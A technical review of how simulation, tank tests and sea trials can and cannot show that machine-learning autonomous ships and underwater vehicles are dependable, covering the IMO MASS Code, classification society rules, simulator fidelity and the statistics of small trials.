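# The limits of simulation and sea trials as evidence that learning autonomous marine systems are dependable

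## Learning marine vehicles and how they are tested

Autonomous marine vehicles are ships, boats and underwater craft that steer themselves for all or part of a voyage. Engineers once wrote all the control software for these vehicles by hand, but they now produce a growing share of it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match recorded examples or score well in practice runs. Before a vehicle goes into service, a maritime authority or a classification society (a private body that certifies ships against technical rules) usually judges whether it is fit to sail. That judgement rests largely on simulation and on sea trials, which are planned tests of the real vehicle in open water. Both methods suit machines that continue to behave as they did during testing. A vehicle that is still learning may change its behaviour,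 and even one that has stopped learning can respond in ways that its engineers neither specified nor thought to test.

### The vehicles and their learned parts

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries its own power and runs without a cable to the surface. Scientists use AUVs to photograph reefs, map the seabed and follow animals. Underwater gliders are a slower kind that move by changing their buoyancy and can stay out for months. Uncrewed surface boats survey harbours and collect ocean data, some using only wind and solar power. Autonomous cargo ships are the largest and rarest of these vehicles. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) described the Norwegian operator Massterly's plan to run vessels for the companies Yara and ASKO, with a crew at first and without one from 2024. Crewless commercial ships were still few in May 2026, when the International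 Maritime Organization adopted the MASS Code for them (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

Marine vehicles can use machine learning for perception, planning, control and fault diagnosis. In perception, a neural network detects and classifies other ships from camera or radar data. Murray and colleagues think AI is best suited to this task because its domain is fairly constrained. Planning, which includes collision avoidance, is harder to define. The international collision regulations generally cover two ships at a time and leave the rest to "good seamanship", so the right manoeuvre depends partly on what a human officer on the other ship chooses to do. The control layer, beneath planning, turns a desired position or heading into commands to thrusters and rudders many times a second. Learned models can also help diagnose faults by using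 sensor readings to work out which equipment has failed and how badly.

### Three kinds of learning system

How much a test can show depends first of all on whether the learned part still changes once the vehicle is in service.

A system is *fixed after training* when its learned parameters no longer change after release. *CORL-AUV* (Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers of this kind for a 25.9 kg AUV. The team trained them by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, using 10,000 simulated copies of the vehicle in parallel. The finished controller converts the vehicle's speeds, orientation and distance from the goal into thruster commands. The team ran such controllers on the real vehicle without further training, in a tank and in Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands. A controller like this still reacts to every sensor reading,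 but the rule that links readings to commands stays the same, so the controller being tested is the one that will later go to sea.

In *bounded adaptation*, a system adjusts a limited set of parameters during operation, within limits set by its designers. Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) on simulated boats with randomly varied dynamics, then ran it without retraining on two real surface vessels. A learned module uses the boat's recent behaviour to estimate a numerical description of its dynamics, which the policy uses in steering. The adaptive policy had up to 58% less position error than learned controllers without this ability, and approached the accuracy of a controller tuned for the particular boat. Only the description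 changed during operation, while the network's parameters stayed fixed. The system would fully qualify as bounded adaptation if its designers also confined the description to a range fixed in advance. With or without that limit, an assessor has to test a family of behaviours rather than one.

*In-service learning* changes the learned parts themselves after release, using new data, either on board or through updates from shore. Kormushev and Ahmadzadeh's *Robot Learning for Persistent Autonomy* describes an experiment that shows why this is useful. Their AUV, the Girona 500, had five thrusters, two of which drove it forward. The original controller took it 3 m ahead without trouble. When they switched off the right forward thruster and repeated the run, the controller kept issuing the same pattern of commands without using the sideways thruster to compensate, and the vehicle drifted further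 and further off course. Their recovery method marks the dead thruster in a mathematical model of the vehicle, searches on that model for a policy that brings the vehicle as close as possible to its target, and then switches control to that policy. The real AUV followed nearly the path that the simulation had predicted, even though the model left out a manipulator arm that the vehicle was carrying. Kormushev and Ahmadzadeh assumed a working fault detector, so the experiment tested recovery but not diagnosis. No earlier trial could have tested the new policy, because it did not exist until after the thruster was switched off.

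Learning systems today are usually fixed after training. Dokkar, Clua and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Ocean Engineering*, reviewed 36 studies of world models, which are learned models that predict how a vehicle and its surroundings will change, and found that most of the models stay fixed during evaluation. Some of those studies concern land robots and road vehicles, so they are only indirect evidence about ships. However, people concerned with approval also tend to favour fixed systems. Murray and colleagues called it "not realistic" to include learning in a safety-certified autonomous vehicle, since after some time in operation the system would no longer be the one that passed. The classification society Bureau Veritas has since provided for such learning in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which recommend that a qualified human expert continuously supervise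 any continuous learning.

In-service learning is still largely a research subject. Tešnar, Wehbe and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Modeling of AUV Dynamics with Limited Resources*, studied how an AUV could keep updating its model of its own motion without losing what it had already learned, but they used data recorded earlier in a saltwater basin. *Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot in which one AI agent writes stricter instructions for another based on its performance. The robot's real-world runs took place in a cluttered tank.

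### Dependability, and the terms for measuring it

Assessors hope to establish that these systems are dependable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A vessel that has never failed is dependable in this sense only if there is good reason to expect it to keep working without failure. A companion definition gives the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Dependability includes several attributes, among them reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service) and safety (absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment). These attributes can conflict. A survey boat that stopped whenever its camera gave a doubtful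 picture might be safe enough in quiet waters, but it would hardly ever be available.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Weed wound round a propeller is a fault. It may cause an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, such as an estimate of thrust that is too high. A failure occurs only when the service itself goes wrong, as when the boat leaves its track. Many errors never lead to a failure, so a trial without failures can still have had many faults.

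Engineers measure how frequently a vessel fails by its *failure rate*, the expected number of failures of a stated kind per operating hour. This rate means little without the vessel's *operational profile*, the probabilities of different conditions and demands in real use, such as the share of hours spent in steep waves or the chance in any hour that another ship crosses ahead. If an owner moves a boat from a sheltered bay to a busy strait, its failure rate may well rise although nothing on board has changed.

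The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the range of external conditions and internal faults in which the designers intend the system to work. In its worked example of an autonomous ship, Bureau Veritas requires visibility greater than 2 nautical miles, no extreme weather within 200 nautical miles and at least 90% data coverage from the sensors. Bureau Veritas uses the term a little more narrowly and describes most degraded and failed states in a companion document, the operational envelope. An ODD sets limits but does not specify how often each condition occurs, so two vessels can share an ODD and have very different profiles if one operates mostly in the middle of the range and the other near the edge.

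### The ladder from simulator to sea

Developers usually test in a series of settings, each more realistic than the last and most used for fewer hours. Dokkar and colleagues grade evidence about marine systems in roughly this order, from simulation through hardware-in-the-loop and model-scale tests to full-scale deployment.

In software simulation, the vessel, the water and the sensor readings are all computed. Simulation let Roche and colleagues produce a new controller in 15 minutes or less. A tester can also repeat exactly the same storm, or wreck the same boat a thousand times, at almost no cost. However, the accuracy of the results is limited by how well the program models the physics.

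Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the vessel's real computer, and sometimes its real sensors and actuators, to a simulated sea. The test then includes delays, faulty connections and the limits of the processor, which matter more for systems that adapt. Dokkar and colleagues report that AdaJEPA, a method that updates part of a world model while the model is in use, added only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per step, but the tests ran on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor far more powerful than a small boat would carry.

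A tank or pond adds real water, a real vehicle and measurements that are hard to get elsewhere. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) tested three learned policies on a BlueROV2 Heavy, a small underwater robot, in an indoor tank where an optical tracking system recorded its true position. When experimenters pushed the robot by hand as it held its position, all three policies brought it back. However, the controller also used the tracking system's data, and position data of that quality cannot be counted on in open water, where satellite positioning does not work below the surface. A tank leaves out much else, including most currents and all traffic.

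For large ships, developers also test the controller on a scale model in a basin or on sheltered water. They can try it in waves and through full manoeuvres before risking the real ship. The results do not carry over perfectly to the full-size ship, because friction and wave resistance do not shrink in the same proportion.

Only full-scale trials at sea test the whole system in real conditions, including those nobody thought to simulate. Sea trials vary enormously in size. In Lameshur Bay, Roche and colleagues sent each version of their controller five times round three sides of a 4 m square, about 60 m of travel per version. The version trained with the most detailed model of drag showed a median improvement of 19% in tracking error and 31% in control effort over one trained with a simpler model. This is decent evidence that the controller works in the sea, but almost no evidence about rare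 failures. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) covers two campaigns, of more than three months and 1,000 km in total, in which software replanned the gliders' routes as conditions changed. That total includes time when human pilots were in control, because for part of the campaigns the software had full control only during working hours.

### Why one good result does not carry over

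A marine vehicle operates among other traffic, in varying waves, wind, currents and water density, and sometimes in water too murky for a camera to see through. The vehicle itself also changes. Marine growth fouls its sensors, parts wear, and thrusters break or lose some of their power, as in the Girona 500 experiment. Tešnar and colleagues cite wear, thruster breakdown and changes in water density as reasons for updating an AUV's model during operation.

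The mission is the easiest source to overlook. A survey vehicle may carry a different instrument every month, work in a new area or have to make a turn it has never made before. Roche and colleagues tested a small change of this kind by fixing 0.907 kg, about 3.5% of the vehicle's mass, to the stern of their AUV, which also shifted its balance in the water. They had trained three controllers for that payload, each on a different model of drag. In the tank, one reached every waypoint, while the other two reached none of their 15.

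These sources also combine. A current that a boat can handle with two thrusters may carry it away with only one, and a heavier payload leaves less thrust in reserve in either case. No test programme can try every combination. For related reasons, Murray and colleagues warn that a predefined set of test cases may poorly represent how a learned model performs in operation, and that its performance is bound to change over its life.

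### An invented survey vessel

In an invented example, a neural network steers an uncrewed survey vessel that maps the seabed along a stretch of coast. The developers trained the network in simulation. In the simplest version of the example, the network is fixed after training. In a second version, it may adjust a few steering parameters within set limits as the vessel's load or trim changes. In a third, the operator retrains the network ashore on data from each season's work and sends the new version to the vessel.

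The owner wants at most one dangerous navigation failure per 10,000 operating hours. Before release, the vessel will undergo a 200-hour sea trial, spread over 20 days of 10 hours each. Suppose it completes the trial without a dangerous failure. How well this shows that the vessel meets the target depends partly on statistics, and partly on the weather it happened to meet during those 20 days, which equipment worked or failed, and which instruments were on board.

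## Stating what has to be shown before testing begins

The owner's target for the invented survey vessel is too vague to test. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that the vessel passes 12 m from a moored fishing boat during the sea trial. If nobody wrote down beforehand how close is too close, the developers and the harbour master can disagree about whether the vessel failed, and more data will not settle it. People who set the limit after seeing the result also have a reason to choose one that suits them. An assessor therefore needs a written claim before testing starts that states which failures count, how often they may occur, under what conditions, and for which version of the system.

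What the owner counts as a failure affects how much a trial can reveal. The owner might count only collisions and groundings, or might add every unplanned pass within 20 m of another vessel. Close passes happen more often than collisions, so 200 hours at sea are more likely to include one. However, a rate that would be excellent for close passes may be far too high for collisions, so an owner who widens the definition of failure also needs to reconsider the target rate.

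The hours that count need a definition too. If the vessel lies at anchor for two hours of each trial day while technicians tend the instruments, the trial contains 160 hours under way instead of 200. Fleet size also affects whether the target is strict enough. A vessel that works 2,000 hours a year and exactly meets the target will have a dangerous failure about once in five years, while fifty such vessels will have about ten a year in total. The owner and the authorities have to decide whether that is acceptable, because testing cannot settle the question.

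For the simplest version of the vessel, the finished claim might be that release 1.0 of the steering network, on this hull and with these sensors, will average no more than one collision, grounding or unplanned pass within 20 m per 10,000 hours under way. The claim would cover daytime survey work along this coast, in waves up to 1.5 m, with about a third of the hours near the shipping lane. If the network is allowed to adjust some steering parameters, the claim has to cover every setting within the permitted limits. If the operator retrains the network each winter, a claim about release 1.0 no longer applies after the first update. The operator then has to make a new claim for each release, or a much harder claim that every network the retraining process produces will meet the target.

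### The MASS Code and the ships it leaves out

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets out a procedure for settling many of these points before full-scale tests. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is not binding, and a ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, may accept a different process.

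The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO left out passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The last group would include many research and hydrographic vessels. The Code is for surface ships, so it doesn't cover underwater vehicles. SOLAS chapter I also generally exempts cargo ships of less than 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), and IMO only invites governments to apply the Code to autonomous ships below that size "as far as practicable". Uncrewed survey boats are usually much smaller than this. The owner of the invented vessel could therefore use the Code as a model, but might well have no duty to follow it even if it were binding.

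### From concept of operations to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The party seeking approval works through them with the flag State's maritime authority, starting from a *concept of operations*. This document describes what the ship is for, which functions are autonomous, who supervises them and from where. IMO makes it the basis for the assessment at every step.

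The next item is the *operational envelope*, a description of what the whole ship can and cannot do, including in any degraded state the designers can reasonably foresee. Each autonomous system has its own ODD within the envelope. IMO's suggested contents include wind, sea state, visibility, water depth and traffic, such as a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each system should also be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD, so a 1.5 m wave limit for the survey vessel would be of little use without a way to measure or forecast the waves. If one system leaves its ODD, the ship may continue in a degraded state as long as it stays within its envelope. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition meant to avoid harm. Like an ODD, the envelope need not include frequencies, so an owner who wants to claim a failure rate has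 to add the operational profile separately.

The risk assessment then covers hazards within the envelope. The designers have to consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a voltage dip that restarts the radar and the steering computer. They should remove hazards where possible and otherwise add independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is greater.

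IMO's basic principle is a level of safety "that is expected of a conventional ship", but the Code contains no numerical failure rate. The authority and the applicant agree on the detailed criteria, so a figure such as one failure per 10,000 hours applies only if they adopt it. This is demanding work for the authority. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that some delegations at the adopting session warned that many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing autonomous ships. Two flag States could plausibly accept quite different criteria for the same vessel.

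The criteria lead into a *verification and validation plan*. In IMO's terms, verification checks that the ship and its systems meet the technical requirements at a given stage of development, while validation is meant to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation. The plan should cover high-risk functions, conditions at the edges of the design, reactions to faults, fallback states, and wrong or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. It should also ensure that the tests create no new hazards. The applicant submits the plan for approval before testing begins, and each test report should link the results to it.

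This is the procedure's best protection against setting the criteria after the results are known, but it is incomplete. IMO also allows updates to the plan, and to the document that records the basis for approval, in light of test results. This is reasonable because a trial may reveal a hazard that nobody had considered, but it would also let an owner redefine a dangerous pass after the ninth day. An assessor should keep the original claim on file and ask for the reason behind every later change.

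Before the full-scale test, the authority can issue a *provisional certificate*, which lets the ship begin operating in a stated area for a stated period. By then the applicant should have tested the individual systems, and the authority should have accepted any simulation results that the plan calls for. The ship should also have extra layers of protection during the tests, for example by running in a different mode from the one in the final design. This added protection is sensible, but it complicates the claim. If a safety crew is aboard the survey vessel for its 200 hours and takes the helm twice, the owner needs a rule, written in advance, for whether those takeovers count as failures.

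For *final approval*, the applicant completes the tests, summarises the case that the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, and proposes future surveys and operating restrictions. A survey and the MASS Safety Certificate follow. The model certificate includes the statement that the autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". The record attached to it has tables for modes of operation, environmental limits and fallback states, but no separate line for a software version or a failure rate. These are two of the four parts of the survey vessel's claim, and they would appear on its papers only if someone chose to add them.

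### Tests, and systems that learn

Under paragraph 3.5 of IMO's annex 1, tests of certain systems "may include an element of simulation-based testing", but this "should not replace full-scale testing." Elsewhere in the annex, IMO recommends model tests or simulations to verify the control system before the full-scale test. However, the Code sets no standard for how closely a simulator must match the ship and no minimum number of trial scenarios or hours, so a two-hour trial and a 200-hour trial could both satisfy paragraph 3.5.

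Testing should continue after approval. Under paragraph 10.2, the continued effectiveness of software should be tested and assured throughout its life, and paragraph 10.6 applies the same principle to robustness, meaning consistent performance in varied circumstances. This is reasonable for a learning system, but neither paragraph specifies what to test or how often.

Two other provisions are hard to reconcile when the software learns. Under paragraph 9.5, systems should be able to "adapt to changing environments, tasks, and user requirements" and to accept updates. Under paragraph 5.2.2.4, an additional survey should follow major modifications to systems related to autonomous functions, such as updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability of any software system". The two provisions work together well enough for ordinary software, because engineers install a new version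 on a known date and a surveyor can come afterwards, but a system that adapts continuously has no such date.

The Code has no rule on in-service learning and does not mention machine learning, although IMO (2026) announced it as support for "AI-enabled" ships. This omission fits the stated aim of a technology-neutral code, but it leaves assessors with general provisions that fit some of the three versions of the survey vessel better than others. A network that is fixed after training presents no special difficulty. Bounded adaptation can probably be treated as part of the approved design if the approval covers the full range of settings, because changes within that range do not modify what the authority approved. The retrained network is harder to assess because the authority must decide whether each winter's update is "major", which IMO does not define.

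The rules for reassessment also have a gap. The operator should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, but part of the risk assessment should be repeated during operation when a change alters that concept. A retrained network could steer differently near another ship while still doing the same job in the same waters, so the concept of operations would not change. A careful authority would use its discretion to ask for a new assessment anyway, but it would be better if the Code made this explicit.

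### The timetable to 2032

IMO could still close these gaps in the binding version of the Code, which it plans to develop in 2028, adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's record of the May session, several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

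Before then, IMO intends to gather evidence through an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed to the phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework and deferred the discussion to the next session, MSC 112. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December it had no outcome. The draft instructions for the working group include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. The template's fields matter because later assessors could estimate failure rates from reports that recorded failures together with operating hours, conditions and software versions, but not from reports of incidents alone.

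### What classification societies add

Classification societies have gone further than IMO on the software itself. Bureau Veritas distinguishes *retraining*, which updates a model by training it on new data, from *continuous learning*, in which updates never stop. Its guidelines also call for managing data quality throughout a system's life, because shifts in operating conditions and data sources can change how a model behaves. The society's ordinary rules have also begun to include machine learning, which *NR467 Rules for the Classification of Steel Ships Main Changes* (2026) lists among the changes to the chapter on how ships gain, keep and lose their class.

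The Bureau Veritas guidelines exclude the integration of a learning system into a larger system. The survey vessel's owner is making a claim about the whole boat, in which the network depends on thrusters, a power supply and several sensors, so evidence that the network is sound is only part of what the owner needs.

The word "validation" can also mislead. Bureau Veritas defines validation of a model as comparing configurations to choose the best one, as is usual in machine learning. For IMO, validation is meant to prove that the ship is safe in real operation. A developer could truthfully call a steering network "validated" even if it has never been to sea, so an assessor should ask which meaning the developer intends.

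The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) treats autonomy function by function. The society adds a label to the class certificate, such as AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), which denotes autonomous navigation under periodic supervision by operators on board and ashore. A further entry grades the consequences if the function fails. The label specifies which function the approval covers and how closely people supervise it, but it includes no failure rate. The society considers fully autonomous, uncrewed vessels case by case, so the invented survey vessel would need an individual review. The requirements do not apply to underwater vehicles.

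Small vessels can also be reviewed this way. The Norwegian classification society DNV has verified designs for crewed and uncrewed vessels from 7 m to 78 m, including survey vessels. Its labels for autonomous and remotely operated ships cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions, and distinguish four categories from remote control to full autonomy. DNV combines a broad risk assessment with specific functional requirements, and has deliberately kept the scheme flexible.

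### Whether crewed ships face an easier test

Naval engineers may reasonably ask whether all this holds autonomous vessels to a higher standard than crewed ones. A shipyard typically takes a new crewed ship to sea for a few days, measures its speed, turning circle and stopping distance, checks the engines and steering gear, and hands it over. Nobody asks the future master to demonstrate a failure rate, and the sea service and examinations required for officers' licences do not measure one. Officers get tired, pick up new habits long after their last examination, and reason in ways that cannot be inspected. A shipping company can replace the whole crew without repeating the sea trial, but an owner who replaces a steering network may have to arrange another survey.

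The objection is especially strong for small vessels. An uncrewed survey boat puts no crew at risk, and a light boat usually does less damage in a collision than a heavy one. If approval costs so much that owners keep using crewed boats, surveyors will continue to work on deck in bad weather, and a rule meant to improve safety may reduce it. Some of the official wording also suggests a standard higher than equal safety. The goal in DNV's guideline is navigation "equivalent or better" than with navigators on board, and DNV describes its newer labels as a route to ["equivalent or higher safety"](DNV).

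A crewed ship's sea trial tests its hull and machinery. The evidence about navigation comes from the officers' training and sea service, and from a long record of how people with similar licences behave and make mistakes. An officer who has handled fog in one strait will probably cope with it in another, and investigators have some idea of when that expectation fails. A newly trained network has no comparable record, so its developers have to supply evidence that the crewed ship's owner could take for granted, even if both ships must meet the same safety standard.

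Copies of a network also share its weaknesses. If fifty survey boats run the same release and it misjudges a tug with a long tow, all fifty may make the same mistake, whereas fifty officers probably would not. A bad update can also reach the whole fleet overnight, while an officer's bad habit affects one ship at a time.

IMO still requires licensed people, so part of the older evidence still applies. A human master remains responsible for the ship, and remote operators should meet at least the international qualification standard for seafarers and have ample time and information to take over. For a closely supervised vessel, their competence is a legitimate part of the case. It counts for less when the radio link is poor or a dangerous situation develops faster than someone ashore can understand it.

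The reply justifies asking for different evidence, but it does not justify any particular number. The owner's target of one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours has to be compared with the record of crewed boats doing similar work. If those boats had one such failure per 4,000 hours, the target would be two and a half times as strict as their record, and the naval engineers would be right about this vessel. The owner could still choose the stricter figure, but should present it as a choice. The comparison may be hard to make, because crews are more likely to report a collision than a close pass that nobody else saw.

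## Checking whether the simulator behaves like the real vessel

If the developers run 10,000 simulated copies of the survey vessel at once at normal speed, they collect 10,000 hours of steering in one hour. Those hours are evidence about the real vessel only to the extent that the simulated vessel moves, senses and responds in the same way, so an assessor has to examine the simulator before giving its results any weight.

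### What a marine simulator computes

A simulator works in small time steps. At each step the program adds up the forces on the hull, calculates how the vessel's speed and rotation change, moves the vessel, and generates the sensor readings for the controller's next decision. Lazouski, Sheltraw and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, describe such a program for the BlueBoat, a small uncrewed surface boat. In simplified notation, it solves this equation of motion:

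M·a + C(v)·v + D(v)·v + g(x) = F(thrusters) + F(waves)

Here, a is the vessel's acceleration, v its velocity, and x its position and tilt. M stands for mass and resistance to rotation, C for the apparent forces that arise when the hull turns, D for drag, and g for the combined effect of weight and buoyancy.

An accelerating hull pushes some of the surrounding water along, so it behaves as if it were heavier. *Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development* (2025) treats this *added mass* as a virtual mass that acts when a body speeds up or slows down. Lazouski and colleagues left out a separate term for added mass and treated drag in each direction as independent of motion in the others. These simplifications are reasonable for a slow surface boat but riskier for a submerged vehicle, which has water on all sides.

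Drag is a common source of simulator error. Engineers can measure it by cutting the thrusters and recording how the vessel slows down. Lazouski and colleagues fitted forward drag to seven such runs and turning drag to seven more, and both models matched the data closely. They set the drag on sideways, vertical, rolling and pitching motion by hand, because the runs had barely produced those motions. The simulator's output looks equally precise whether drag was measured or set by hand, so an assessor should ask which values came from measurements.

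Computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates the flow of water around a digital model of the hull, can replace some of these measurements. Roche and colleagues needed about 100 seconds to compute each case and estimated that covering every combination of speeds and rotations would take decades. They therefore calculated straight-line motion and rotation separately, and trained neural networks to approximate the results. In CFD cases that combined both kinds of motion, the networks' mean force error was 8.3 newtons, compared with 18.5 newtons for a common shortcut that treats the vehicle as a box. Because these errors are measured against CFD results, they don't show how accurately either method predicts the forces on a real vehicle at sea.

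The thruster model converts commands into force. The simplest version assumes that the force appears at once. *Learning to Dock* (Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues, 2025), a simulation-only study of underwater docking, makes this assumption. Real thrusters take time to change speed, may not respond to very small commands, and can push harder in one direction than in the other.

Waves and currents are harder to check because testers cannot produce particular sea conditions on demand. Lazouski and colleagues built their water surface from 1,000 wave components and confirmed that the simulated boat rose and fell almost exactly with the simulated waves. This shows that the program works as intended, but not that a real BlueBoat would move in the same way. They had no field measurements of its roll for comparison. Models of currents can be even simpler. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026)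 combined a main flow in one direction with small random disturbances, which suits many coasts over short periods but would miss a strong eddy behind a breakwater.

A simulator can have excellent sensor models but weak physics. *OceanSim* (2025) models underwater sensors in detail, but not the flow of water or its effect on the robot. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) notes that widely used platforms often lack realistic motion sensors and magnetic disturbances. Realistic images of the sea are therefore not evidence that the simulated boat handles correctly or that its compass has the same errors as a real one.

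### Why learning makes simulator errors more dangerous

Reinforcement learning keeps whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, whereas an engineer who writes a steering rule by hand usually has a physical reason for it. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* warns that some learning methods may exploit non-physical effects in the simulator when the sensor and environment models are inaccurate.

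Suppose the survey vessel's simulated thrusters can reverse instantly, while the real ones need two seconds. During training, the network may learn to hold its course by switching the thrusters rapidly between ahead and astern. The vessel would then steer well in the simulator but swing from side to side at sea. Another 10,000 hours in the same simulator would not expose the problem, because the test would contain the same error as the training.

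Testing a controller in a second simulator with separately written physics can catch programming mistakes and quirks of one physics engine. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a boat's controller in Isaac Lab and tested it in Gazebo. However, both simulators used the same measured drag values and thrust curve, so a bad measurement would have affected both.

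Developers can also make the second simulator deliberately harsh. *AquaOrbit* (Yao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) did this for an underwater robot that circles a visual marker, simulating unfavourable water resistance and frequent interruptions to the robot's view. The robot completed all 20 simulated runs with a fixed marker and all 20 with a moving one. In an indoor pond it completed 29 of 35 runs, although these did not match the simulated runs one for one. Three of the six failures happened near the pond floor, and another happened when the marker came loose. The real robot moved more smoothly than the simulated one but kept its camera on the marker slightly less accurately, so a simulator can underestimate one aspect of performance while overestimating another.

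### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs on the real vehicle. To measure it, testers choose a metric, run the same tasks under the same conditions in both settings, and take the mean absolute difference over the n matched pairs of runs:

gap = (1/n) × Σ |simulated result − real result|

The absolute value prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose the survey vessel strays 2 m from its line in one simulated run and 6 m in another, but 6 m and 2 m in the matching runs on the water. It strays 4 m on average in both settings, but the gap is 4 m because the simulator was wrong by 4 m each time. The gap depends on the controller, the metric and the conditions, so a simulator has no single gap.

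Batista and colleagues made this comparison with the Kingfisher, a twin-hulled boat 1.35 m long and weighing about 36 kg, which they had adapted to collect floating waste. Its steering network was small, took about ten minutes to train, and did not change after training. In each run the boat had to reach a point 3, 6 or 9 m away, in one of five directions up to 30° to either side. A run succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the point on its first approach.

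They ran these 15 goals under 14 conditions, which gave 210 simulated runs and 210 matching field runs. The disturbances included a weakened thruster, a 5.2 kg payload mounted off centre, and errors in the apparent position of the target. In both settings, software supplied the target's position in place of a real camera, so differences in camera images could not affect the comparison. The field runs took place outdoors, though not necessarily at sea.

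The table gives eight of the 14 conditions. Effort is the sum of the thruster commands per metre of straight-line distance, and excess turning is any rotation beyond what the boat needed to face its target.

| Condition | Successes of 15, simulated | Successes of 15, field | Effort, simulated | Effort, field | Excess turning, simulated | Excess turning, field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 12° | 10° |
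| Right thruster command halved | 15 | 14 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 18° | 18° |
| Payload 10 cm off centre | 15 | 15 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 14° | 16° |
| Payload 20 cm off centre | 15 | 15 | 39.1 | 42.1 | 19° | 14° |
| Target error of up to 50 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 33.6 | 29° | 21° |
| Strong combination of disturbances | 15 | 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 | 60° | 36° |
| Trained without the rate limiter | 14 | 11 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 127° | 123° |
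| The same, with position data 0.1 s late | 10 | 9 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 132° | 118° |

Across all 14 conditions, the boat succeeded in 204 simulated runs and 199 field runs. Most gaps were small, typically no more than 2 cm in the final distance from the target. But the published gaps are differences between the two averages, which can hide disagreement between individual runs. In the last row of the table, the success rates differ by 0.07. If the simulated failures occurred on the same goals as the real ones, the formula above also gives a gap of 0.07, but if they all occurred on different goals, it gives 0.73.

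Batista and colleagues measured the signals reaching the boat's motor controllers and discovered that a program built into the thruster electronics limited how fast commands could change. With this rate limiter, switching from full astern to full ahead took up to two seconds. They trained one controller without the delay, then tested it with the delay present, in a simulator and on a boat. Its success rate was 0.93 in simulation and 0.73 in the field, and the boat swung about heavily in both. The test simulator predicted most of this trouble only because someone had measured the electronics and added the limiter to the simulation.

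A different error appeared with the payload 10 cm off centre. Effort rose by about 9% in simulation but 25% in the field, although the boat still reached every target. Batista and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to drag and shifts in balance their model did not capture. An owner who planned a day's survey from such a simulation could run short of battery power far from harbour.

### What 15 runs can establish

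The perfect scores in the table, 15 successes in 15 runs, rule out only failure probabilities above about 18% at 95% confidence. A controller that failed 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 15 runs, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. Even this bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the 15 goals represent the ones the boat will meet.

Combining the conditions helps a little. The controller trained with the limiter failed once in 180 field runs, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 2.6%. That figure applies to an equal mixture of 12 test conditions, which no real operational profile would match. The runs were also very short. At about two seconds per metre, all 210 field runs total roughly 45 minutes of scored steering, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a system meets a target of one failure per 10,000 hours.

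The difference between 14 and 11 successes is not statistically clear either. If failure were equally likely in both settings, five failures would split four to one or more unevenly about a third of the time. Pairing the runs by goal does not change this. The experiment therefore does not show that the simulator overestimated this controller's success rate. It gives much better evidence that leaving out the limiter makes the steering worse, because excess turning rose about tenfold in both settings. With so few runs, testers can often learn more from a continuous measurement than from a count of successes.

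### Domain randomization and its limits

Many developers try to reduce the gap between the simulator and the real vessel by training on many variants of the simulated vessel. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) defines this technique, *domain randomization*, as varying physical parameters during training so that a controller does not overfit to one version of the simulator. For example, Yao and colleagues varied added mass and drag from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values.

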